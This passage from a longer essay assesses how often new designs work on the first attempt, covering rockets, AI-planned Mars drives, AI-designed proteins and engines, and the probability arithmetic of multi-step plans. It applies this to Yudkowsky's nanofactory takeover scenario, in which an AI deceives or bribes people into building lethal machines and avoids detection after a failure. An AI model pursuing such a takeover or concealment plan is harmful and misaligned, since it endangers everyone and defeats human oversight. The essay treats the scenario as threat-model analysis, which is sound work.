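Bravo was a first-attempt success in the narrowest sense, because the bomb exploded. A plan that needs an effect of at least a certain size can still succeed when the result is two and a half times larger than predicted, but it may fail if it also has to avoid damaging something nearby. The physicists who designed Bravo had measurements from dozens of earlier nuclear tests, yet one wrong assumption made their prediction useless for safety.

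### Mistakes and missing facts

A very careful reasoner could have prevented some of these failures with information people already had. The Ariane 5 engineers had the guidance software and the new trajectory. Hubble's makers had two measurements showing that the mirror had the wrong shape. These cases support the idea that much of our need for trial and error comes from human sloppiness.

Others depended on facts that nobody had. The Bravo team couldn't have worked out exactly how their fuel would behave from the existing measurements, however careful they were. Europe's Schiaparelli lander, which crashed on Mars in 2016, is somewhere in between. It swung under its parachute much more than simulations had predicted, which overloaded a sensor, and the software then calculated that the lander was below ground while it was still almost four kilometres up. The engineers couldn't have known exactly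 how the parachute would behave, but they could have written software that rejected a negative altitude.

If better reasoning prevented half of the failures among brand-new rockets, the failure rate would fall from 45 percent to about 23 percent. To get the rate below 5 percent, it would have to prevent about nine failures in ten. Launch statistics don't show which is more realistic, because they record which part failed more often than what someone could have known beforehand.

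The lists also leave out many attempts, because they don't include companies that ran out of money before their first launch or designs that engineers gave up on. Companies also drop rockets after a bad start. Relativity Space raised over $1.3 billion, then cancelled its Terran 1 after one unsuccessful flight (Kulu, 2025). The Space Review found that newcomers do much better by their third launch, but suggests that this may be partly because many of the weaker ones have gone out of business by then.

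A failure rate of 45 percent, or even 10 percent, counts only the faults that got past years of testing. It leaves out the mistakes that engineers caught on the ground, which is the most important omission for an AI that wanted to avoid experiments. Curiosity's original heat shield, for example, failed in a laboratory five years before the landing, so it isn't on any list of failed missions.

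## How AI-made designs and plans have fared on first use

People designed the rockets and spacecraft in those records. Far fewer AI-made designs and plans have been tried, but since 2024 there have been enough to compare. They range from a driving route for a robot that engineers knew very well to proteins that nobody had made before.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes across Mars that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so drivers on Earth can't steer it directly. They send it a series of waypoints and find out later how the drive went. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an older rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

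Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the Perseverance rover. Claude studied orbital images and slope measurements, joined ten-metre segments into a route, and then reviewed and revised its own work. The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

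NASA JPL describes the routes as made without any input from human route planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the drivers reviewed Claude's plans and made minor changes. They adjusted the route in one narrow corridor because ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The rover can also steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself, so it had some feedback while carrying out the plan.

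Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence, since a planner whose routes failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. The drivers' review is better evidence, because people who had planned such routes for years found little to correct. But Claude was planning a familiar kind of trip for a proven machine. Perseverance had been on Mars since February 2021, and the engineers used their simulation of it every day and had nearly five years of real drives to compare it with.

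### A computer that started first time

Quilter sells software that lays out circuit boards by placing the parts and routing the copper tracks between them. In December 2025 the company announced that a computer with 843 parts, laid out by its AI on two boards, had started the first time engineers assembled it and switched it on.

Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that the engineers started with a circuit the chipmaker NXP had already published. They aimed to keep it identical so that if the computer didn't work, they would know the layout was to blame. They placed the connectors by hand and decided roughly which area of the board each group of parts should occupy. The AI then placed the other parts and ran the tracks.

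The software took 27 hours to produce several ranked layouts with 98 percent of the connections complete, and an engineer spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the result. Specialists had quoted 428 hours to do the whole layout by hand, according to Quilter's *Project Speedrun*.

Before the complete computer's first start, the engineers had already tested one of its two boards, the baseboard that carries the connectors, with an NXP processor module that they knew worked. The finished computer then handled a camera, a display and a network connection at the same time without crashing. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) lists what the engineers still had to check, including heat, radio interference, a fast expansion link and whether the computer would keep working over long periods.

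VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer* cites Quilter's own research suggesting that only about 10 percent of first board versions work correctly. If that is right, it is impressive that Quilter's board started on the first try. But the company has an interest in making manual design look unreliable, and a board that starts perfectly can still fail a later test for heat or interference. Quilter had also practised on simpler boards in 2023 and 2024.

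Quilter's computer shows that software can now do a large part of a circuit-board designer's job. It doesn't weaken the argument in *Making Nanobots*, because every chip on the board came with a data sheet.

### Rocket engines

The Dubai company LEAP 71 has tried something with fewer proven components. Its software, Noyron, turns a specification, such as the thrust and the fuel, into a complete rocket engine design that can be 3D printed. The company's engineers have written physical laws, design rules and manufacturing limits into Noyron. It seems closer to an elaborate engineering program than to a language model like Claude, so calling its engines "AI-designed" is a little loose.

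The first engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and produced 5,000 newtons of thrust, roughly enough to lift half a tonne. Engineers fired it in England in June 2024, and it worked on the first attempt. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*, a note from Airborne Engineering, which runs the test site, confirms the thrust and a long burn.

LEAP 71 stresses that Noyron designed the engine without human intervention. University of Sheffield staff advised the company and prepared the engine for firing, and the university credits their guidance and experience with ensuring that it worked first time. Both claims could be true, because the Sheffield team gave its advice while LEAP 71 was still developing the software. Noyron may have contained a good deal of other people's practical knowledge by the time it produced the design.

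In December 2024 LEAP 71 fired an aerospike, a rocket engine whose exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike instead of out of a bell-shaped nozzle. The spike sits in gas as hot as 3,500°C, and very few teams have managed to keep one cool enough. LEAP 71's chief executive, Josefine Lissner, said that virtually everything on the engine was new and untested. The company didn't expect the engine to work the first time, but it did, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine*.

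LEAP 71's engine is probably the best recent example of a novel design working on its first attempt, but it was only a partial success because it ran hotter than intended. LEAP 71 cut the engine open to study it instead of risking more firings.

LEAP 71 had also corrected Noyron's heat calculations before firing the aerospike, because the June engine had stayed cooler than the software predicted. If the aerospike had been the company's first engine, its design would have contained the same error, though nobody knows whether that would have ruined it.

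LEAP 71 later moved to methane, which is harder to model because its density changes a lot with temperature and pressure. It fired two methane engines with four times the thrust of the earlier ones. The engine with the ordinary nozzle ran steadily. The aerospike reached full pressure but completed only one burn because of start-up problems, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. Lissner now says Noyron gets kerosene engines right the first time and is close to doing so with methane.

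By then the company had test-fired engines about once a month for 18 months. Each engine was a first attempt, but the software that designed it had been revised many times. An AI could similarly improve its methods on harmless machines, then build a dangerous one without a trial run. The methane aerospike suggests that such lessons transfer only partly, since those from kerosene engines were enough for it to reach full pressure but not to start reliably.

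In March 2026 Aspire Space (2026) announced that a manufacturer had printed a much larger Noyron aerospike, with ten times the thrust of the methane engines and its first firing scheduled for later in the year. The Exploration Company, a European space firm that has licensed Noyron, will still put every design through its usual tests, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*.

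These examples can't provide a success rate, because Quilter and LEAP 71 chose which projects to publicise, and a company whose AI-designed engine exploded might not announce it.

### Proteins tested in one batch

Protein design provides much better data, because a laboratory can make and test dozens of designs at once. Researchers usually want a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target molecule. Many medicines work by sticking to a protein in the body and blocking it. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind.

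A few years ago, researchers had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 computer-made designs to find some binders. Now they often need only a few dozen.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports the most complete recent test, in which Anthropic had two versions of Claude design protein binders on their own. People chose the targets, wrote about 16,000 words of instructions and paid for the computing. Claude then had 24 to 48 hours to read about each target, choose where on its surface a binder should attach, run publicly available design programs and deliver a ranked list of 30 designs per target.

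Two outside laboratories made the proteins exactly as Claude had specified them, without knowing which version of Claude had produced each design or how highly Claude had ranked it. 354 of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements bound, or 27 percent. Shanehsazzadeh counts every design, including the failures, so this rate is a much better guide to reliability than a single success in a press release.

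Other systems have had both lower and higher success rates. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports that 16 percent of the antibodies designed by Chai-2, an AI model from Chai Discovery, bound their targets. Antibodies are harder to design than the small proteins Claude worked on. At the top of the range, *ProteoCraft* (2026) describes a system whose designs for PD-L1, a protein that helps some cancers hide from the immune system, bound 83 percent of the time.

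| Designs | Number tested | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chai-2's antibodies, 2025 | up to 20 for each of 52 targets | 16% |
| Claude's small proteins, August 2026 | 1,320 | 27% |
| Claude's first choice for each target | 41 | 49% |
| Antibody fragments for a single target, November 2026 | 9 | 44% |
| Small proteins for PD-L1, November 2026 | 35 | 83% |

The 44 percent figure is inflated because it leaves out any designs that the laboratory couldn't produce well enough to test. The 83 percent figure comes from a single, extremely well-studied target, and the same system might do much worse on an obscure one.

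These designs were all first attempts in the sense that nobody had tested or improved them in a laboratory, but the AIs drew on a great deal of earlier data. The design programs learned from measured protein structures, as AlphaFold did. Anthropic also chose Claude's scoring method by checking how well it sorted 3,532 designs that laboratories had already tested. Without those experiments, Claude would have been much worse at judging which designs to put first.

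Claude also did well against other designers. In an open competition to bind a human protein called RBX1, nine of 245 comparable entries had succeeded, while 28 of Claude's 90 designs did. Claude's reading list included the competition results, so it could learn from other people's failures before it began.

### Why twenty tries differ from one

A scientist looking for a new medicine usually needs only one design that works. If each design independently has a 20 percent chance of binding, the chance that all 20 in a batch fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent, so the scientist gets at least one binder nearly 99 percent of the time.

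A plan that depends on one particular design has at most a 20 percent chance of working. That hit rate can be excellent for a laboratory, which can test many designs, but it is far too low for a plan with a single attempt. A plan could include all 20 designs, but only if the failures do no harm and nobody needs to know in advance which design will work.

Claude's first-choice designs, one for each target, bound their target 49 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the full lists of designs. This is useful progress, but a plan that needed Claude's first choice to work would have been about as likely to fail as to succeed.

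The 99 percent figure is also right only if each design's chance of success is independent of the others', which the real results don't show. At a hit rate of 16 percent, 20 independent designs would include at least one binder about 97 percent of the time, but Chai Discovery reports that Chai-2 found one for slightly fewer than half of its targets.

Both figures roughly fit a simple model in which half the targets are impossible for Chai-2 and each design for the other half has a 32 percent chance of success. The average hit rate is then 16 percent. Twenty designs are almost always enough to get a success on a target that is possible, so about 50 percent of all targets get one. Making 200 designs instead of 20 would not help with an impossible target, because they would all fail from a common cause, as the paint panels did.

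Claude's results vary just as much. For TREM2, a receptor on human immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound. Two versions of Claude produced three ranked lists for this target, and 29 of the 30 designs in the lists' top tens bound. A plan that needed a TREM2 binder could have relied on almost any of those 30. But none of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein, bound. Other researchers have made binders for it, so the task was possible.

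The programs Claude used give each design a confidence score, but the scores were almost no help in predicting this. The median score for the maltose-binding designs was only slightly lower than for VEGF-A, a human growth factor that 54 of 90 designs bound. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that testing is still the only way to find out which targets have worked.

Unfamiliarity explains some of the failures. Three of 90 designs bound BBF-14, a target that researchers designed on a computer and that does not exist in nature. That result is a reason to doubt that today's methods would work on entirely artificial molecular machines. But maltose-binding protein is natural and well studied, so unfamiliarity can't explain all the failures.

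Luck also seems to matter. Of the 150 designs for TNFα, a human protein involved in inflammation, 12 bound. All 12 came from one version of Claude, and eight were variations on a single shape. Without that shape, Claude would have lost most of its successes. Each campaign ran only once, so it's unclear whether the other version was worse at this target or just unlucky.

Binding is also a fairly modest goal. The laboratories didn't test whether Claude's proteins had any useful effect or had folded into the intended shapes. A medicine also has to reach the right part of the body without doing harm. A part for a molecular machine might have to move repeatedly, fit several other parts and survive in its surroundings. The hit rate for such parts could be much lower.

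### Laboratories directed by AI

When a first batch isn't good enough, an AI can use the results to design the next one. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that designed aptamers, short pieces of genetic material that fold and stick to a target. The agents proposed about 1,000 candidates per round, and a laboratory tested them and returned the measurements.

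One target was myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. In the first round, 20 of the 196 new designs (10 percent) bound to it. The hit rate fell to 4 percent in the second round, partly because the researchers removed designs that stuck to the test equipment instead of the target. It rose to 34 percent (184 of 549) in the third round.

The researchers also tried to predict the third-round results with existing computer programs to see whether calculation could have replaced the laboratory rounds. Laboratory feedback worked better than the programs. But the researchers had also given the agents new tools after the first round, so the measurements may explain only part of the improvement.

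OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The method involves mixing the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, sources of energy and various chemicals. There are far too many possible recipes to test them all, and changing one ingredient can alter the effect of another. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed the recipes, robots mixed them, and GPT-5 used the results to design more.

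Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report that the lab tested 29,527 different recipes for making protein in six rounds over six months. GPT-5 designed the first round using only what it had learned in training, and those recipes already produced protein. The later rounds lowered the cost of a gram of protein to $422, 40 percent below the best published figure of $698.

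Besides carrying supplies, Ginkgo's staff changed some of the ingredients so that the robots could measure them more accurately, after GPT-5 noticed that identical mixtures were giving very different results. They also bought new chemicals that GPT-5 suggested. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, then gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper by the team that held the previous record.

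Performance jumped in the next round, but because people had made all these changes at once, no one can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's own experiments. There is some evidence that GPT-5 could have managed without the paper, because it had already suggested several of the ingredients important to the earlier record before seeing the paper.

The experiments also showed that yield depended on the container, which would be easy to miss in a single attempt. The cheapest recipe, unchanged, produced about ten times as much protein in small tubes as in the tiny wells where the robots had tested it, probably because the tubes let in more oxygen. An AI that designed a process for one container and used it in another could be wrong about the yield by a factor of ten even if it got the chemistry right.

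The reactions ran for about 20 hours, so six rounds would have taken only five days of reaction time if all the tests in each round had run side by side. The rest of the six months went to other work, such as designing and preparing the tests, sharing equipment and fixing problems. This supports the idea that experiments could go much faster, perhaps many times faster in a case like this, but would still be needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) likewise describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of biology and automated laboratories as the way to remove it.

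### Which tasks work first time

The two Mars drives Claude planned both succeeded, but nearly three-quarters of the proteins it designed failed. The difference probably has more to do with the tasks than with Claude's ability. JPL's engineers could catch a bad route in a simulation they had used alongside real drives for years, whereas the protein designers had no comparably reliable test outside the laboratory.

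AI systems can produce plans and designs that work the first time when the machine is familiar or the design consists mostly of proven components. LEAP 71's kerosene engines suggest that some new designs can also work the first time after similar ones have been tested repeatedly. For a new protein, the first choice works about half the time on average, but it is nearly certain to work for some targets and has almost no chance for others. AI-directed laboratories still needed several rounds of experiments to find good aptamers or beat the best published recipe.

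Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky can fairly reply that these systems are far from superintelligent and are improving quickly. By Chai Discovery's account, hit rates for computer-designed antibodies were below 0.1 percent before Chai-2. Raising the rate to 16 percent cuts the number of failed designs per success by a factor of more than a hundred. A much better AI might raise it further without any new measurements of the target.

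For a plan with one attempt, knowing which designs will fail may matter more than raising the average success rate. An AI that could recognise the easy cases could choose a task like binding TREM2 and avoid one like binding maltose-binding protein. Drexler's advice that engineers avoid the unknown depends on the same ability. Claude's scores were somewhat informative, since targets with higher scores tended to have higher hit rates, but they were too crude to separate the worst failures from the successes.

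## How to judge a multi-step plan that cannot be rehearsed

A scientist who needs one working protein can test 20 designs and keep one that works. But when a plan has 20 steps that must all work, a single failure can ruin it. The arithmetic for such plans is simple, but two careful people can apply it to the same plan and get very different answers.

### Multiplying the steps

If every step has to work, the chance that the plan succeeds is

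P(plan works) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × …

Here A₁ means that step 1 works, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step works if all the earlier ones did.

If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of working. For the plan to have a 90 percent chance, each step must have a 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5 percent, chance. Each step's failure rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 190.

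| Steps | Plan works if each step has 95% | Plan works if each step has 99% | Needed per step for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 99.9% |

These figures describe a plan with no spare parts and nobody watching. Engineers rarely work like that if they can avoid it.

### Backups and shared mistakes

Imagine a chemical plant that runs a process in 20 steps, each driven by a pump with a 95 percent chance of starting. If the owner installs several pumps at a step and any one of them will do, the chance that the step works is

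1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance for one pump and k is the number of pumps. With two pumps this is 99.75 percent, and the whole process now works 95 percent of the time instead of 36.

Building a second complete plant would help much less. The chance that at least one of two plants gets through all 20 steps is 59 percent, because each can fail at any step. Spare pumps do better because a fault at one step doesn't undo the other 19 steps, but somebody or something has to notice the failed pump and start the spare.

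The formula assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a supplier delivered the wrong grease for both, they will seize up together. Let c be the chance of a shared mistake that stops every pump at a step, and let p be the chance that a pump works when there is no such mistake. The step then works with probability

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

This cannot exceed 1 − c, no matter how many pumps the owner buys. The table keeps each pump's reliability at 95 percent and varies what fraction of its failures the spare would share.

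| Share of failures with a common cause | 20 steps, one backup each | 20 steps, unlimited backups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | almost 100% |
| One in ten | 87% | 90% |
| Half | 59% | 60% |

If half of a pump's failures have causes that would also disable its backups, the first backup provides nearly all the benefit that identical backups can provide. To do better, the owner has to buy a different kind of pump that uses different grease. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit was useless because it ran the same software as the main one.

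### Margins, repairs and other routes

A design margin makes each step more reliable without duplicating anything. Suppose a footbridge must carry 100 tonnes, and the errors in the engineer's strength calculations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. If the engineer aims for exactly 100 tonnes, half of the bridges will be too weak. Aiming for 140 tonnes cuts that to 2.3 percent, and aiming for 160 cuts it to about 0.13 percent. A plan that needs 20 of these bridges to hold would have a 63 percent chance of success with the smaller margin and a 97 percent chance with the larger one.

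Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell has a large safety margin. According to Yudkowsky and Soares in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Freitas calculated that the cell's tiny pressure tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and planned to fill it to only 1,000, so the tank would hold even if the calculation were wrong by a factor of 50. But the margin covers only pressure, and wouldn't help if nobody could make a flawless tank.

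Some quantities also have to fall within a narrow range. The glue on a sticky note must hold the paper but still peel off, so making it ten times stronger would ruin the note.

Feedback during execution helps in another way. Suppose the plant has no spare pumps, but a technician notices 90 percent of failures and can repair 95 percent of those in time. If d is the chance of noticing and r is the chance of a successful repair, each step works with probability

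p + (1 − p) × d × r

which is 99.3 percent here. The 20-step process then works 86 percent of the time. Living cells rely heavily on this. When a cell copies its DNA, it initially makes roughly one mistake per 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair reduce that to about one in a billion.

An AI can repair its plan after a failed step only if the failure doesn't end the plan. If the first failed step leads people to switch the AI off, noticing the failure doesn't help it.

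The same condition applies to alternative plans. Three independent plans, each with a 36 percent chance of working, give a 74 percent chance that at least one works. An AI could rely on that figure only if it could run all three at once, or if the failure of one didn't alert anybody to the others.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky distrusts estimating the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

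Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, examines what went wrong. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Trump had passed the first four against expectations, so he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. Silver knew to use conditional probabilities, but it is hard to imagine in advance how much a run of surprises would change your mind.

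This error can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new AI is equally likely to be brilliant at engineering or merely good, and wants to know its chance of completing a 20-step plan. A brilliant AI succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time and a good one 60 percent. Using the average of 79.5 percent for every step gives the plan a 1 percent chance of success. The right answer is 41 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is brilliant, and a brilliant AI completes all 20 steps 82 percent of the time. If the AI succeeds at the first five steps, the forecaster should be 92 percent sure that it is brilliant and give the next step a 96 percent chance.

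Shared causes make steps and backups tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that every step in a chain succeeds but also the chance that all the backups fail at once.

Arbital lists other problems. People prefer moderate probabilities such as 70 or 80 percent, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, and a sceptic will be tempted to do so. People also forget that a step may be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump already had enough delegates. Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed" and concludes that forecasters should give it up.

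That goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. The objection can only be to the steps people choose and the numbers they assign to them. Yudkowsky had singled out a multi-stage estimate about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk, who made that estimate, agrees that people can misuse the method but defends using it carefully.

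People can also err in the other direction. In a 1974 passage quoted on the decision-making blog Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In one experiment from that period, people could bet on an event with a 50 percent chance, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red. Most preferred the marbles, although the chance of drawing seven reds is only 48 percent (0.9⁷).

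The two findings are compatible. Someone who judges a whole plan at a glance is too optimistic because their estimate stays too close to the high probability that a single step succeeds, while multiplying cautious estimates for every step gives a result that is too pessimistic.

Lists of alternative routes have a similar weakness, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If an AI has ten independent ways to take over, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If the true chance for each is 2 percent, the total is 18 percent. Few people can tell by intuition whether a strange event has a 2 or a 10 percent chance.

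A forecaster can catch the error by splitting a step in two and estimating each half. If the whole step was given 80 percent and each half is also given 80 percent, the two halves multiply to 64 percent, although the plan hasn't changed. The forecaster should then correct the estimates before multiplying the plan's steps together.

### A rocket, part by part

The method works much better when the numbers come from a record of real failures. Cross and Vesely found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights by experienced rocket makers and sorted them by the part responsible. They used the results to estimate the risk for an imaginary new rocket with two stages, three main engines, two solid-fuel boosters and two upper-stage engines.

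Upper-stage engines, for example, had failed three times out of 148, or 2.03 percent. The new rocket has two of them and needs both, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 0.0203)², or 4.0 percent. The same calculation was done for seven classes of part, and the seven chances of success were then multiplied together.

| Part | Number on the rocket | Chance of failure, no credit for earlier use | With credit for proven parts |
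|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics and software | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage engines | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid-fuel boosters | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Separation of the stages | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Release of the nose cone | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Systems that steer the engines | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Whole rocket | | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The total of 13.4 percent is higher than the average of 10 percent because this rocket has more engines than most. In the last column, Cross and Vesely treat the boosters, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering systems, which come from older rockets, as if they had already made five successful flights on the new one. This removes a third of the risk, and nearly all the rest comes from the new parts.

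Successful flights quickly lower the estimated chance that the next flight will fail. It drops from 13.4 to 7.0 percent after one success, and to 1.3 percent after ten successes with no failures, because ten flights would probably have exposed any serious mistake in the design.

The standard risk calculation, probabilistic risk assessment, describes a mature rocket. Analysts work out which combinations of faults would destroy the rocket and how often each fault should occur. They leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, faulty installation and unexpected effects of the environment. They also miss mistakes that make several parts fail together, which engineers often can't find until they test the whole system.

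To combine the two kinds of estimate, Cross and Vesely use

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

where p₀ is the standard estimate for a mature rocket, pₑ is the estimate from early flights, and f is the fraction of the early risk that remains. Suppose the standard analysis gives 1 percent and the record of first flights gives 10. An engineer who thinks that ground testing has removed half of the early risk sets f to 0.5 and gets 5.5 percent.

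The argument about superintelligence is largely about f. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently good reasoner to find almost all the mistakes before anyone builds the machine, which would bring f close to zero. Cross and Vesely allow for something like this. They say a programme that found and corrected every hidden fault before launch would deserve credit for ten flights. But they let engineers earn credit partly through extra testing and past use of the parts, and would give none to a new, untested technology.

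Even these estimates are rough, because each class of part had only one to three failures. Three failures in 148 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4 to 6 percent. The paper also warns that new technology may fail in ways that have never happened before, which no record of past failures can include.

### The nanofactory plan

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a plan with much less of a record to draw on. An AI with internet access orders proteins from commercial suppliers and persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple nanofactory that builds more capable machines, which eventually kill everyone.

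Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might think of something better. A low probability for this plan therefore wouldn't show that people are safe. But calling the plan a lower bound implies that it would work, so it's fair to ask how likely that is.

In 2023 a computational physicist divided the plan into five requirements and asked whether an AI could meet each one within the first few tries, with almost no experiments. The AI must deal with people without making them suspicious. Its proteins must form a working factory. That factory must build a better one. The machines from the better factory must affect the human body as intended. Finally, they must do so all over the world before anyone can respond.

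The physicist thought the persuasion would be easy, since it mostly requires passing for a human in short exchanges. The physicist also accepted the step of building the better factory, because the mistakes involved would do the AI little harm. The protein factory seemed unlikely to work. If it had to receive instructions as electrical signals, for example, the AI would need to predict the factory's electrical properties, using one uncertain model that depends on another. The physicist also doubted that anyone could predict the effects on every human body, or the conditions all over the planet, well enough to succeed without practice.

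Overall, the physicist estimated a more than 99 percent chance that at least one requirement is out of reach, but presented the verdicts on individual steps as guesses. Some of those verdicts have become dated since 2023, especially those that depend on what chemists can build.

### Placing atoms one pair at a time

Mechanosynthesis means building a molecule by pushing its pieces into position, so that bonds form where the builder wants them. Ordinary chemists mix ingredients and let them collide at random. A Drexler-style nanofactory would depend on mechanosynthesis, which for a long time existed mainly on paper.

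Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led a group in the 2000s that simulated tools for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In an early simulation the tool failed four times out of five, while in a later, more detailed one it worked every time. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began attempting this in the lab in 2008. His team spent ten months getting a few blurry images of a diamond surface, then switched to silicon. Freitas and Merkle's group had assumed in its simulations that someone could find the right spot on the diamond. In 2023 the computational physicist considered this line of research fairly dead and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace.

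CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since revived it, with Freitas and Merkle among the researchers. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally images a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current, but chemists can rarely be sure how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. CBN reverses this setup by moving a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure and can then react with the chip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports using this method to remove single hydrogen atoms from chosen places, with success in 27 of 28 trials.

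Adding atoms was harder at first. The molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms, which must bond to the chip and let go of the molecule. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by only about half a percent, too little to predict which would break. On bare silicon, the pair stayed on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, the molecule pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Because the results were so unpredictable, the team could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer.

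The team then designed a tool just for removing silicon. They replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, which strengthened the bond to the carbon pair by about 5 percent, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The redesign is a good example of a design margin, and the team had predicted the direction of the improvement. Even so, 163 successes can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1.8 percent. At that rate, a 20-step sequence would work only 69 percent of the time.

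The chemists got better results adding carbon when they first covered the chip with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for a structure that takes four steps to build.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
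| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The four rates multiply to 70 percent. The last step is probably the least reliable because the new carbon can attach to the neighbouring chain. A reaction that works well in one place may work less well beside a newly added structure.

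The chemists check their work as it happens, so they don't depend on that 70 percent. They lower the chip towards the molecule in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre and take an image after each step to see whether something has reacted. Blue and colleagues also removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind. Using such methods, Cowie and colleagues built an X-shaped pattern from 18 carbon atoms.

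A useful machine would be much bigger. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a design for a molecular arm with 2,596 atoms. Assembling it two atoms at a time would take about 1,300 steps. If each step had a 97 percent chance of success, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be practically zero. Reaching 90 percent would require a failure rate of about one in 12,000 per step, or very reliable repairs along the way.

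CBN's experiments take place in a vacuum, mostly at about −269°C, and use a large microscope for positioning. Yudkowsky's first factory would have to use proteins instead. The results are therefore good evidence that chemists can build with positioned carbon atoms, but only weak evidence that a protein factory could. CBN also wants to sell the technology and doesn't publish its underlying data, but the field is no longer "fairly dead."

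### Drexler's case

Drexler has argued since 1981 that molecular manufacturing is possible, and he set out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). He chose designs that were easy to analyse over those that would perform best. For instance, his computer designs use sliding diamond rods because he could calculate their behaviour more easily than that of electronic parts of that size.

*If Anyone Builds It* also argues from biology. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. Every cell also contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins according to instructions, and proteins can make other materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could use ribosomes to make its first tools, then use those to make others from stronger materials.

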